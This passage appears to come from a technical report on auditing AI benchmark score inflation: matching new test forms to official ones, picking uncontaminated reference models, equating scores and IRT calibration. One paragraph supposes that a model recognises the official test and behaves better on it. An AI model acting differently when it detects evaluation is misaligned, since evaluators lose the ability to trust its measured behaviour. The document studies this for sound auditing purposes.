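Errors that many tasks share don't average out. Suppose the official lengths are expert estimates that are consistently 30% too low, while the auditor times the new tasks accurately. An official task with a stated length of 60 minutes really takes about 86, which makes it 0.44 units harder than its mirror. A system that solves half of the mirrors would solve only about 39% of the official tasks, so 11 points of inflation could go undetected.

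### A matching procedure

An auditor can match long tasks in six steps:

1. Sort the official tasks by family, required skills and special demands, such as asking the user for missing information or noticing a message that arrives midway.
2. Write each mirror within the same family and with the same demands.
3. Have one group of people attempt both forms, without letting anyone see both tasks of a pair.
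4. Compare typical times, the spread of times and the share of people who succeed.
5. Match the scoring rules and the software environment.
6. Run several reference models on both forms, revise the pairs that differ most, and repeat the check with new runs.

In step 3, the auditor should record how long failed attempts lasted. With survival analysis, the auditor can treat a failed attempt that ended after two hours as a completion time of at least two hours instead of discarding it. This works well if people stop because of a time limit, but less well if they stop because they realize they can't solve the task.

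The spread of completion times matters because tasks with the same geometric mean can be very different. If four people each take an hour, the task's length is 60 minutes. If two people spot a trick and finish in 20 minutes while two others take three hours, the length is still 60 minutes, but success depends much more on a single insight. Kwa and colleagues also found that agents do worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, such as those with changing environments or limited resources. They scored tasks on 16 such factors, which an auditor could use as a checklist.

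Scoring rules can change difficulty without changing human time much. OSWorld 2.0 tasks average 27 checkpoints, and an agent must pass every checkpoint in a task to complete it. If an agent has an independent 95% chance of passing each checkpoint, it completes 36% of tasks with 20 checkpoints but only 21% of tasks with 30. For tasks with a continuous score, such as how much faster a program runs, the pass mark also needs to be matched across forms. METR gives its machine-learning research tasks a fixed length of eight hours and sets the pass mark at the average score people reach in about that time.

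The environment includes the scaffold. When METR moved to new evaluation software, it ran five models on the same tasks with both the old and the new software. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with the old software, while the other three models' scores did not differ significantly.

The pilot should again use a few runs from each of many models. Nguyen and Fithian found that when one system repeated a task, all its runs had the same result in 83% of cases. If the runs were independent, with the success rates predicted from task length, this would happen in about 60% of cases. When every reference model fails a task, partial scores can still show that agents get much further in the official version than in its mirror. Measured times are as noisy as pass rates, so the final comparison needs new timings as well as new runs.

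Paying people to complete the tasks may cost more than running the AI on them. The median task in OSWorld 2.0 takes a person 1.6 hours. For 50 pairs of tasks of that length, four attempts per task would take 640 hours and cost $64,000 at $100 an hour. If half the attempts fail, getting four successes per task would take about twice as many attempts.

### Tasks longer than 16 hours

Measuring the most capable systems now requires tasks longer than those in most existing suites. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The auditor needs harder tasks to keep such systems from scoring near the ceiling, but the lengths of these tasks are the least certain. METR's suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for only five of them.

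Joining short tasks doesn't produce a long one. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could work on them in parallel. In a truly long task, such as debugging a complex system, each step depends on what earlier steps revealed. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the roughly linear relation between log time and difficulty may not hold for tasks longer than those METR has tested.

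Results can also be fragile when few tasks are of the relevant length. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, points out that only 14 tasks in METR's original suite were in the range that mattered most for the leading models of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that took people one to two hours but none that took two to four hours, so its estimated horizon was 59 minutes.

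A new form for current systems might have 20 pairs of 24-hour tasks. Four human attempts at each task would take 3,840 hours, compared with 2,529 hours for all the timed attempts in Kwa and colleagues' original study. If a system solved about half of the tasks, the 95% interval around the gap between its scores on the two forms would extend about 31 percentage points either way, or about 24 points if results within pairs correlated at 0.4. With so few tasks, an auditor could detect only very large score inflation, even if the two forms were perfectly matched.

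## Choosing the examinees who link the two forms

However well the auditor matches the items, the two forms will probably differ slightly in difficulty. To measure that difference, the auditor needs examinees whose results link the forms. The choice of examinees matters more in an inflation audit than in an ordinary exam, where almost any large group of candidates will do, because the wrong examinees can hide all of the inflation.

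### How exam agencies link two forms

Moses describes the main designs, which differ in who takes which items.

| Design | Who takes what | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Single group | everyone takes both forms | taking one form doesn't affect results on the other |
| Random groups | chance decides which form each person takes | the groups are large enough to be about equally able |
| Anchor items | different groups take different forms that share some items | the shared items show how much the groups differ in ability |
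| Pre-equating | people taking the old form also answer some new items | the new items are as hard there as in the finished new form |

The single-group design needs the fewest people. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 10 and the two forms correlate at 0.9. If 20 people take both forms, the estimated difference in difficulty has a standard error of 1 point. With random groups, the same precision requires 200 people per form, because the groups also differ in ability by chance. But people who take two long tests get tired, or learn something from the first that helps with the second. In a *counterbalanced* version, half the group takes the official form first and half takes the new form first, which shows how large these order effects are.

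Agencies use anchor items, which appear on both forms, when the groups may differ in ability, like this year's applicants and last year's. If this year's group scores 5 points higher on the anchor items, the agency assumes the group is about 5 points more able and attributes any other difference in scores to the forms. This works only if the anchor items represent the whole test. Moses gives a long-standing minimum of 20 anchor items or 20% of the test.

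Pre-equating provides a score conversion before anyone has taken the new form as a whole. Moses notes that specialists usually advise against it, partly because an item's difficulty can change with its position and the items around it.

### What changes with AI examinees

AI systems don't get tired, and a system that starts every item in a fresh session remembers nothing from one form to the next. This eliminates order effects, so the single-group design is the obvious choice. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses this design to calibrate large benchmarks in pieces, because fitting its statistical model to all the items at once would take too much computing. Every language model answers every item, so the language models link the pieces and the method needs no anchor items.

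Order effects return if anything carries over between sessions. An agent that keeps notes can use what it learned on one form when it takes the other. If the developer trains on logged requests, a model that the auditor tests in March and again in June may have learned the March items by then. The safest approach is to run both forms on one fixed version of the model within a few days and to delete any notes between the two forms.

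The auditor can also repeat each form as often as the budget allows, but a hundred runs of one model still count as one examinee. There aren't many models to choose from, and many are related. If 20 models come from four families of five, and the score gaps within a family correlate at 0.5, the earlier formula gives an effective sample size of only about 7 unrelated models. Zheng and Yang, in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, cite research showing that the usual ways of fitting IRT models can be unreliable with so few examinees.

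Nobody draws these models at random from a population, either, so an auditor can't generalize the conversion the way an exam agency can to American high-school seniors. The auditor's conversion holds for the models that took both forms and perhaps for similar ones. Companies replace their models within months, so the audited system may soon be stronger than anything in the reference group. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes this problem for a set of items calibrated on a fixed panel of models. When a new model is outside the panel's range, the set may have too few items near the level where the model begins to fail, which makes the model's ability hard to estimate. The paper's solution is to generate new items near that level. An auditor can't add items to the official form, and so needs reference examinees near the audited system's level.

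Some models may also recognize that they are taking a test and behave differently. Exam agencies face a milder version of this problem with anchor sections that don't count towards the score. Moses warns that test-takers must not be able to identify these sections, because they might not try as hard on them. If a model recognizes only the famous official form and refuses more harmful requests there, its scores on the two forms will differ, and the difference fits the definition of inflation. But a model that recognizes both forms as tests may behave equally well on both, and then the score gap won't show that it behaves differently when tested.

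### How equating can hide inflation

Suppose five models link the two forms. Without inflation, they would average 70 on the official form and 68 on the audit form, which is 2 points harder. But all five have seen the official items, which raises their official average by 6 points, to 76. The auditor attributes the whole 8-point difference between the forms to difficulty and adds 8 points to every audit score.

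The table shows what happens to three systems that would each score 80 on the official form without inflation.

| True inflation | Official score | Audit score | Converted audit score | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 78 | 86 | −6 |
| 6 | 86 | 78 | 86 | 0 |
| 10 | 90 | 78 | 86 | 4 |

The remaining gap is the system's own inflation minus the average inflation of the linking models. The auditor can tell which systems are more inflated than others, but not whether the whole field is inflated. A system with typical inflation looks clean, and a clean system's official score looks too low. Adding more linking models doesn't help if they have all seen the official items too.

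If only a minority of the linking models have seen the items, the median gap is safer than the average. With gaps of 2, 2, 2, 8 and 8 points, the average is 4.4 but the median is 2. Some models have small gaps by luck, so keeping only the models with small gaps would make the form difference look too small. That would exaggerate the inflation of the audited system. Evidence that a linking model hasn't seen the items has to come from something other than its gap, such as its training date or a searchable copy of its training data.

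Official items also fail as anchors once models have seen them. Suppose an auditor has old results on the official form from models that are no longer available. To link the forms, the auditor includes 40 official items in the audit form and gives it to current models. The current models are as able as the old ones, which scored 70% on both the official form and those 40 items. But the current models have memorized some of the 40, so they score 80% on them and 68% on the new items. The auditor concludes that the current models are 10 points better and would have scored 80% on the official form. The new items therefore seem 12 points harder than the official ones, when they are only 2 points harder.

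Jurich (2011), in *The Impact of Cheating on IRT Equating*, simulated this problem for human exams. Two 100-item forms shared 20 anchor items, and 3,000 simulated people took each form. Either 10% or 50% of those taking the new form had already seen a quarter or all of the anchor items, which raised their chance of answering each one correctly by up to 50 percentage points. The cheating raised the converted scores of everyone who took that form, including the honest test-takers, because it made the new items look harder than they were. Jurich tried five methods of putting the items on a common scale, and none adequately reduced the effect. Jurich, DeMars and Goodman (2012), in *Investigating the Impact of Compromised Anchor Items on IRT Equating*, reported the same result for the one method they examined.

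Exposure in AI audits could be worse than in Jurich's worst case, where half the group had seen every anchor item, because every developer can download a public benchmark. Checking the anchors for differential item functioning would catch exposed items if there were only a few, since they would be unusually easy for the newer models. If the models have seen all the anchors, none will stand out. Exposure would also distort pre-equating, because new items will look too hard if models answer them alongside official items they have memorized.

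### Who can serve as a reference examinee

Models trained before the official form existed can't have learned it. Haimes and colleagues think that comparing the scores of many such models, of varying ability, on the two forms would probably be enough to judge equivalence, along with a simple check by people. But the old models that still run tend to be weak, like the three they used. The difference between the forms shrinks near the bottom of the scale, so weak models' scores are little help in estimating its size at the audited system's level. An early training date also isn't enough if the official items came from older public material. For example, a new coding test may be built from ten-year-old bug reports whose solutions were online long before the test existed.

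Human examinees are an alternative, as long as they haven't seen the official items. They can also notice faults that a model can't report reliably, such as a question with missing information. Their main weakness is that an item's difficulty for people may be a poor guide to its difficulty for AI.

Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, compared human and model answers directly, though on a questionnaire rather than a test of ability. In their data, 6,245 Korean adults rated how well they could do 14 computer and phone tasks without help. Song and Hong had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, answer the same questions in the roles of 1,300 invented people with matching ages, education, regions and sexes.

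On the computer questions, people chose the lowest of the four answers 21.5% of the time, and the model chose it 0.2% of the time. About 14% of the people chose it for every computer question, but none of the model's invented respondents did. For 12 of the 14 questions, the model's answers were more predictable than they would be under a Rasch model fitted to the human answers. The other two questions, both about scanning for malware, were 1.8 units harder on the Rasch scale for the model than for people, relative to the rest. On an ability test, a difference of that size would lower a 50% chance of success to 14%. If 10 of the 200 items on an audit form were this much harder for AI systems than for people, and none of the official items were, mid-range AI systems would score about 2 percentage points lower on the audit form, while people would find the forms equally hard.

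This is only indirect evidence, because a single model was describing the skills of invented people, not solving problems. But Song and Hong cite an earlier study of algebra questions in which language models also covered a narrower range of ability than people did. Song and Hong's results also suggest that an auditor with too few examinees can't create more by asking one model to play weaker test-takers. For people described as not having used the internet in the past month, the model chose the lowest answer to only 17% of the computer questions, while real people in that situation chose it 78% of the time. A standard reliability coefficient wouldn't have revealed the problem, since it was about 0.94 for the model and 0.97 for the people on these questions.

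If the makers of the official form kept some of their original items secret, the auditor may not need outside examinees, because the audited system can serve as its own reference. Suppose it scores 85% on the official form, 80% on the secret items and 77% on the audit form. Of the 8-point gap between the official and audit forms, about 3 points come from the audit form being harder for this system than the secret items, and about 5 are inflation. This works only if the makers chose the secret items at random and nobody leaked them.

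Few benchmarks have sealed items, and the ones that do may have too few. With 50 items, the 95% margin of error around a score of 80% is about 11 points. Haimes and colleagues suggest that benchmark makers could withhold part of their data, regularly compare scores on the public and private parts, and retire a benchmark when they find significant inflation. They note that this would be a lot of work and no platform makes it easy. Each use also risks exposing the sealed items if the audited model runs on its developer's servers.

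The auditor can also create reference examinees by training two copies of an open model, one with the official items in its training data and one without. For example:

| Copy of the model | Official score | Audit score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the official items | 62 | 60 | 2 |
| Trained with the official items | 90 | 66 | 24 |

The clean copy shows that the audit form is 2 points harder than the official form. The other copy gained 28 points on the official form, 6 of which carried over to the audit form, so the audit can detect 22 of the 28. No other kind of reference shows how much of a known advantage the audit form would miss.

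This method works only if the open model hadn't learned the official items before the auditor began. That is hard to establish unless its makers published all its training data, and even then searches can miss reworded copies. The model may also be much weaker than the audited system. Training it repeatedly on the official items is heavier exposure than a few solutions on a web page, so the 22 points show that the audit form can detect strong exposure, but not necessarily mild exposure.

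An auditor should use more than one kind of reference if possible, because their weaknesses differ. If old models, clean open models and people all score about 2 points lower on the audit form, they are unlikely to all be misleading in the same way. If their results differ, the auditor should give the most weight to clean models near the audited system's level and report a wider range for the form difference.

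### When the forms suit some model families better

Even a clean reference model can mislead the auditor if it comes from a different family than the audited system. An item has *differential item functioning* (DIF) when it is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. For instance, a question about Chinese tax law might be easier for one company's models than for equally capable models from another. If both forms have a similar share of such items, the effect cancels out in the score gap. But suppose 30 of the 200 items on the audit form are one Rasch unit harder for the audited system's family, and none of the official items are. A mid-range system would then score about 3.5 points lower on the audit form, and a reference model from another family wouldn't show this drop.

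Zheng and Yang looked for such effects in five benchmarks, using results from 1,823 to 5,000 models per benchmark and comparing the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. They split the models in half by owner (the person or company that published them) and used one half to estimate how much each item favored particular families after adjusting for ability. They kept the half of the items with the smallest family effects, preserving the mix of topics and difficulty. They then rescored the other half of the models on those items and compared the results with scores on 1,000 random selections of items with the same size and mix.

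The overall rankings barely changed. Only 2.5% to 4.2% of all comparisons between models from different families reversed. Close comparisons were much less stable, as the table shows for pairs from different families whose original scores were within 1 percentage point of each other.

| Benchmark | Pairs reversed, items with small family effects (%) | Pairs reversed, typical random selection (%) |
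|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1 | 18.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1 | 25.2 |
| MMLU | 40.7 | 16.3 |
| HellaSwag | 30.9 | 11.4 |
| WinoGrande | 33.8 | 34.7 |

Family differences don't explain all of these reversals. In the first four benchmarks, close pairs within a family also reversed about 10 percentage points more often than under random selection. But pairs from different families reversed even more often, and many of the family effects appeared in both halves of the data. Of the 20% of items with the largest effects in one half, between 31.5% and 38.5% were also in the top 20% in the other half, compared with 20% expected by chance.

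An auditor probably can't find the items with large family effects by reading them. Zheng and Yang had two language models label items for ten content features, and none of the features reliably distinguished these items from the rest. No family had an advantage on every benchmark, so an auditor can't simply apply a correction from one test to another.

The study inferred families from the models' names, and differences in ability that its adjustment missed could look like family effects. Removing the half of the items with the largest effects also changes a test more than replacing a form with a carefully matched one. Family effects could therefore explain a score gap of 1 or 2 points, but are less likely to explain a gap of 8.

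DIF on the official form can be a sign of inflation, for example if one company trained its models on 30 official items. Removing those items as unfair would remove the evidence. It is therefore safer to use clean reference models to identify items with DIF, and to apply any exclusions to both forms before looking at the audited system's results.

To check whether a conversion holds across families, the auditor can estimate it without one family, use it to predict that family's official scores from its audit scores, and repeat this for every family. All the models should be clean, and the families should cover similar levels of ability. Otherwise exposure or a ceiling effect could look like a difference between families.

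Suppose the audit form is 1, 2, 4 and 5 points harder for four clean families at about the same level. The average is 3 points, so if the audited system scores 8 points lower on the audit form, the auditor would attribute the other 5 points to inflation. But the audited system often comes from a fifth family, because its relatives may have seen the same training data and so can't be assumed clean. If form differences are normally distributed across families, the 95% interval for a fifth family's difference extends about 6.5 points either side of the average. The estimate of inflation then runs from −1.5 to 11.5 points, even before allowing for error in the audited system's own scores. With ten families and the same spread, it would run from about 0.7 to 9.3. Testing more models from the same four families would hardly narrow the interval, so the auditor should look for models from as many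 unrelated developers as possible.

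## Calibrating items and converting scores between forms

Once clean reference examinees have taken both forms, the auditor needs a rule for converting audit scores to the official scale. The simplest rules use only total scores. More elaborate ones use estimates of each item's difficulty and other properties. Making these estimates is called *calibrating* the items.

### Converting total scores

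Suppose the reference examinees average 72 on the official form, with a standard deviation (SD) of 12, and 68 on the audit form, with an SD of 15. *Mean equating* adds the difference between the averages to every audit score:

converted score = audit score + (official mean − audit mean)

An 80 on the audit form becomes 84. *Linear equating* also adjusts for the difference in spread, by matching scores that are the same number of SDs from the average:

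converted score = official mean + (official SD / audit SD) × (audit score − audit mean)

An 80 now becomes 72 + (12 / 15) × (80 − 68) = 81.6.

*Equipercentile equating* matches scores that have the same share of examinees at or below them. If F_A(x) is the share who score x or lower on the audit form, and F_O is the same for the official form, then

converted score = F_O⁻¹(F_A(audit score))

For example, if 79% of the reference examinees score 80 or lower on the audit form, and 79% score 83 or lower on the official form, an audit score of 80 converts to an official score of 83. This method gives the same answer as linear equating when both sets of scores follow a normal curve. Otherwise, it can capture curves in the relationship that a straight line misses. But it needs many examinees, because with only 20 reference models, each one accounts for 5 percentage points of the distribution. Testing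 agencies usually smooth the two distributions before matching them.

As in the earlier example, a straight line fails at the top of the scale, converting a perfect audit score to 97.6. A curve can avoid this by converting 0 to 0, 100 to 100 and the audit mean to the official mean. One such curve comes from multiplying the odds of every score by the same number. The odds are 68/32 = 2.13 at the audit mean and 72/28 = 2.57 at the official mean, so the multiplier is 1.21. An audit score of 80 has odds of 4, which become 4.84, or a score of 82.9.

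| Method | Audit score 50 | Audit score 80 | Audit score 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conversion | 50.0 | 80.0 | 95.0 |
| Mean | 54.0 | 84.0 | 99.0 |
| Linear | 57.6 | 81.6 | 93.6 |
| Constant odds multiplier | 54.8 | 82.9 | 95.8 |

If the audited system scored 90 on the official form and 80 on the audit form, its estimated inflation is 10 points without conversion, 6 with mean equating, 8.4 with linear equating and 7.1 with the odds multiplier. A developer could fairly ask why the auditor chose one method over another, so the auditor should choose before seeing the audited system's results.

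The usual linear formula assumes that the forms are equally reliable. If extra error accounts for part of the audit scores' wider spread, the slope of 12/15 is too low. Moses gives a version for true scores, which multiplies each SD by the square root of that form's reliability. With reliabilities of 0.95 for the official form and 0.80 for the audit form, the slope rises from 0.80 to 0.87, and an audit score of 80 converts to 82.5.

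### What works with few examinees

School exams provide the best evidence on whether to use the simplest method, or no conversion at all, when there are few examinees. Benton and Carroll (2025), in *The biggest equating study in the world… ever*, compared 69 methods on data from 1,000 real exams set by Cambridge University Press & Assessment. They split each exam into two shorter forms that shared some questions, and applied each method to results from 50 to 2,000 students per form. They then compared the resulting conversion with one calculated from everyone who took the exam, at least 5,000 students.

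In all 60 combinations of sample size, shared questions and group differences, the same 38 methods had a lower average error than leaving scores unconverted. At least one other method also beat each version of mean equating in every combination. With 100 students or fewer per form, the best results mostly came from the Rasch model and from *odds-transform equating*, a new method that draws a curve through the two ends of the scale and the two means. Methods that assume a sensible shape for the curve and estimate very little from the data therefore tended to do best with small samples. With 500 or more students, smoothed equipercentile equating did best if the two groups were equally able, and more flexible IRT models did best if they weren't.

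Most methods gave similar results, and sample size mattered more than the choice among the better methods. When the forms shared a quarter of their questions and the groups were equally able, the best method's average error fell from 2.1% of the maximum score with 50 students per form to 0.4% with 2,000.

An auditor with a dozen clean models has far fewer examinees than the smallest group in this study, but the same models can take both forms, which makes each one more informative. Suppose the gaps between the reference models' scores on the two forms have an SD of 4.5 points. With five unrelated models, the estimated average gap has a standard error of 2 points. Mean equating then replaces the real form difference with an error of about 2 points, so it helps only if the forms differ by more than that. With 20 unrelated models, it helps if the forms differ by more than 1 point.

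The auditor can't use the same five models to decide whether the real difference is below 2 points. Benton and Carroll note that leaving scores unconverted might work better when outside evidence, such as small-scale pretesting or expert judgment, suggests that the forms are similarly difficult. Randomly splitting one large item pool would give even stronger grounds to expect this. An auditor who wrote new items to imitate someone else's rarely has evidence that strong, and should normally convert the scores.

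### Item response models

The Rasch model is the simplest of three common IRT models. The most general of them, the *three-parameter model*, is

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ (theta) is the examinee's ability and b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. The discrimination, a, controls how sharply the chance of success rises with ability, and c is the chance that a very weak examinee succeeds anyway, for example by guessing. The *two-parameter model* sets c to 0. The *one-parameter model* also gives every item the same discrimination, and is called the Rasch model when that value is 1.

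For example, an examinee whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty has a 73% chance of solving it under the Rasch model. If the item's discrimination is 2, the chance is 88%. If the item also has four answer options and a guessing parameter c of 0.25, the chance is 91%.

In *true-score equating*, the auditor converts an audit score by finding the ability at which the expected score on the audit form equals the system's actual score, then calculating the expected score on the official form at that ability. Suppose every official item has a difficulty of 0, every audit item has a difficulty of 0.5, and all discriminations are 1. A score of 60% on the audit form corresponds to an ability of 0.5 + ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.91. A system with that ability is expected to score 71% on the official form.

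*Observed-score equating* instead uses the item response model to predict the distribution of scores on both forms, then matches percentiles. Benton and Carroll found it more accurate for models with varying discriminations, but saw little difference for the Rasch model. Estimating the guessing parameter, c, didn't help. In each of the 60 combinations, every method that used it did worse than at least one simpler method. True-score equating with guessing parameters also leaves some low scores with no corresponding ability. For example, if c is 0.25 for every item, no ability corresponds to an audit score of 22%.

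### Aligning two scales

IRT's ability scale has no natural zero or unit. Take any positive number A and any number B, and change the parameters as follows:

θ* = A × θ + B, b* = A × b + B, a* = a / A

The product a(θ − b) stays the same, so every predicted chance of success does too, and both versions fit any data equally well. Software usually fixes the scale by setting the average ability of the examinees in the data to 0 and the SD to 1. If the official form was calibrated on last year's models and the audit form on this year's, 0 represents a different ability on each scale. To align the scales, the auditor must estimate A and B from items or examinees that the two calibrations share.

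The *mean-sigma method* chooses A and B so that the shared items or examinees have the same mean and SD on both scales. Suppose ten clean models appear in both calibrations. Their abilities average 0.5 with an SD of 1.0 on the audit scale, and 1.1 with an SD of 1.2 on the official scale. Then

A = 1.2 / 1.0 = 1.2

B = 1.1 − 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.5

An audit item with a difficulty of 1.0 and a discrimination of 1.5 has a difficulty of 1.2 × 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.7 and a discrimination of 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25 on the official scale. A system's ability of 2.0 on the audit scale becomes 1.2 × 2.0 + 0.5 = 2.9. The exponent is 1.5 × (2.0 − 1.0) = 1.5 before the conversion and 1.25 × (2.9 − 1.7) = 1.5 after it, so the predicted chance of success is still 82%.

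When examinees provide the link, as in this example, errors in their estimated abilities can distort A. Maximum-likelihood estimates spread out more than the true abilities do, while Bayesian estimates shrink towards the average. If one form is much shorter than the other, its estimates are affected more, so the ratio of SDs partly reflects test length.

When shared items provide the link, mean-sigma uses only their difficulties. An item that nearly every model fails has a very uncertain difficulty, which can shift both the mean and the SD. The *Stocking–Lord method* is less sensitive to this. It chooses A and B to make the expected total score on the shared items agree as closely as possible across the range of abilities, so an uncertain parameter matters only as far as it changes that score. The related Haebara method matches each item's curve separately. In Benton and Carroll's comparison,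 Stocking–Lord consistently did better than Haebara for the more flexible IRT models, though the differences were tiny. Fitting one IRT model to all the data at once generally did slightly better still, and it produces a single scale that needs no alignment.

An auditor whose reference models have taken every item on both forms can calibrate the forms together. Separate calibrations make sense when someone else calibrated the official form or when the data are too large to fit together. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* describes an example of the second case, an adaptive testing system called ATLAS. Its developers used the mean-sigma method to align the separately calibrated pieces, with the models as common examinees.

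### Attaching new items to an existing scale

*Fixed-parameter calibration* avoids the alignment step. The auditor keeps the official items' parameters at their existing values and estimates only the new items' parameters, which puts them on the official scale. Testing agencies extend their item banks in a similar way. Moses describes how they build a form from items with known parameters and new ones, then use the known items to place the new ones on the bank's scale. As with any anchor items, this works only if the models haven't seen the known items.

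Researchers can instead fix the examinees' abilities. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* builds a separate Rasch scale for each of four tasks, such as refusing harmful requests, using nine reference models that each attempt every item 40 times. The same nine models also answer any new items. Suppose a reference model with an ability of 1.0 passes a new item in 16 of 40 runs. Its pass rate of 40% implies a difficulty of 1.0 − ln(0.4 / 0.6) = 1.4. If a model with an ability of 2.0 passes in 26 of 40 runs, that also implies a difficulty of about 1.4, so the two estimates agree. An estimate of 0.3 from a third model would suggest that the item is unusually easy for that model.

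The researchers keep an item only if at least one reference model passes it between 20% and 80% of the time, because an item that every model always passes or always fails has no measurable difficulty. Items that such a filter discards still count towards the official score. If every clean model passes 40 of the 200 official items, an auditor who calculates a conversion from the other 160 has to add those 40 points back before applying it to the published score.

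If two forms share no items and no examinees, an auditor could link them using predictions from language models. For each item, a model predicts how likely a typical member of each of several groups, such as first-year medical students or new doctors, is to answer correctly. For each group, the auditor finds the ability on each form's scale that best fits the predictions, then treats the groups as common examinees and applies mean-sigma. The predictions can be wrong, as long as they are wrong in the same way on both forms.

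On items from the American medical licensing exam, this approach estimates the slope A to within 0.03. The intercept B is less reliable when one form is harder. If the forms' average difficulties differ by 0.25 SDs of ability, B can be off by 0.11, almost half the difference the link is supposed to measure. The method therefore works best when the forms are already equally difficult, which is when the auditor needs it least. It may be useful as a rough check, but its estimate of a form difference wouldn't be strong evidence in a dispute over a score gap of a few points.

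### How many models does IRT need?

Psychometricians developed IRT software for thousands of people answering perhaps a hundred items. AI benchmarks often have more items than models. For example, the IRT analysis in *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a paper describing a shared repository of evaluation results, included data from 69 models on the 198 items of GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 55 models on the 350 items of JudgeBench.

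Adding items doesn't make up for having too few models. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with simulated data. When the number of models stayed fixed, adding items improved the estimates of the models' abilities but generally did little to improve the estimates of the items' difficulties and discriminations. Each new item adds its own unknown parameters, and each item still gets only one answer per model. If 55 models each answer an item of medium difficulty once, the standard error of its estimated difficulty is at least 0.27 units on the Rasch scale.

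Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, examined the problem on a much larger scale. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, simulated answers under three common IRT models, and checked how well the software recovered the known values in 18,000 conditions. They compared four ways of estimating the parameters:

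- Marginal maximum likelihood finds the item parameters that best explain the data, averaging over an assumed distribution of abilities.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many plausible sets of parameters and summarizes them.
- Variational inference replaces that slow sampling with a simpler approximation.
- A pseudo-Siamese neural network, the approach that Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, applied to language models, learns abilities and item parameters in two parallel branches.

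The classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The scalable ones could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few models or when abilities weren't normally distributed. AI data often combine few models with non-normal abilities, for instance when an auditor tests ten frontier models and 30 small open ones, with few in between. The choice of software can also affect accuracy. In the simulations in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, py-irt, which uses variational inference, was substantially less accurate than the alternatives.

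ATLAS used a larger dataset, with results from over 3,000 models on a public leaderboard of open models, which was enough to estimate three parameters for each item. The statistical model's fit was good or acceptable on all five benchmarks. Average RMSEA, a measure of misfit, ranged from 0.044 to 0.069, and by the usual standard values below 0.05 are good and those below 0.08 are acceptable. ATLAS also reports that the item parameters transferred reasonably well to model families and newer models left out of the calibration.

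But 3,000 models from a leaderboard aren't 3,000 independent examinees, because many are adaptations of the same few base models. If they came in groups of 60 relatives whose results on an item correlated at 0.5, they would count as about 98 unrelated models under the earlier formula. They were also tested on public benchmarks that many may have seen, so an inflation audit can't use most of these data and is more likely to have 20 clean models than 3,000.

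With so few models, the main decision is whether to let discrimination vary between items. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found that it varied about tenfold within each of eight safety benchmarks, and statistical tests rejected the equal-discrimination model on all eight. Yet estimates of discrimination are unstable even with far more models than an auditor will have. The researchers divided their 192 models into random halves and fitted the two-parameter model to each. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the 25 items that looked most discriminating in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other. On HarmBench, a similar test, they kept 38%. Items with extreme estimates often have them by luck, and the same selection effect made the rebuilt ImageNet too hard.

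Adding *priors*, which pull extreme estimates towards typical values, raised these figures to 68% and 76%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend such priors for groups of this size. Priors prevent the software from raising an item's discrimination without limit when the item happens to separate the stronger models from the weaker ones perfectly.

For converting total scores, the Rasch model is probably the better choice with fewer than 100 clean models, even though it fits the items less well. Errors in individual items partly cancel out over a whole form, and Benton and Carroll found that IRT conversions stayed accurate even when measures of fit were below the recommended thresholds. Letting discrimination vary between items is easier to justify if the auditor wants to pick items or study them individually. The auditor can check how much the choice matters by converting the scores with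 both the Rasch model and a two-parameter model with priors. If the Rasch model leaves 7 points of inflation and the two-parameter model leaves 6.5, the choice hardly matters. If the two-parameter model leaves only 2, the auditor doesn't have enough data to say which is right, and should report both results.

### Why refusal and over-refusal need separate scales

All the models above assume that a single ability explains an examinee's results. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this for safety benchmarks. They collected one answer to each of 5,255 items from each of up to 192 chat models, then estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately. A single dimension explained 47% of the variation in these abilities, and three explained 77%.

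| Dimension | Benchmarks | How the benchmarks score answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in reverse, OR-Bench-Hard | language models as judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | smaller trained scoring models |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | matching of fixed phrases |

Ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which measures over-refusal, correlated at between −0.67 and −0.77 with ability on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which measure refusal.

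Suppose the official form has 80 harmful and 20 harmless requests, and the audit form has 50 of each. A cautious model refuses 95% of the harmful requests and answers 60% of the harmless ones. A permissive model refuses 75% and answers 95%. Neither model's scores are inflated.

| Model | Official score | Audit score |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 88.0 | 77.5 |
| Permissive | 79.0 | 85.0 |

A conversion that was right for both would have to turn 77.5 into 88 and 85 into 79, but no equating method lets a higher audit score become a lower official score. An IRT model with one ability also fails, because greater strictness raises the chance of success on some items and lowers it on others. The auditor has to calibrate the two kinds of request separately, convert each score on its own scale and report two score gaps. If the official form publishes only a combined score, the auditor can convert the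 parts and then combine them in the official proportions.

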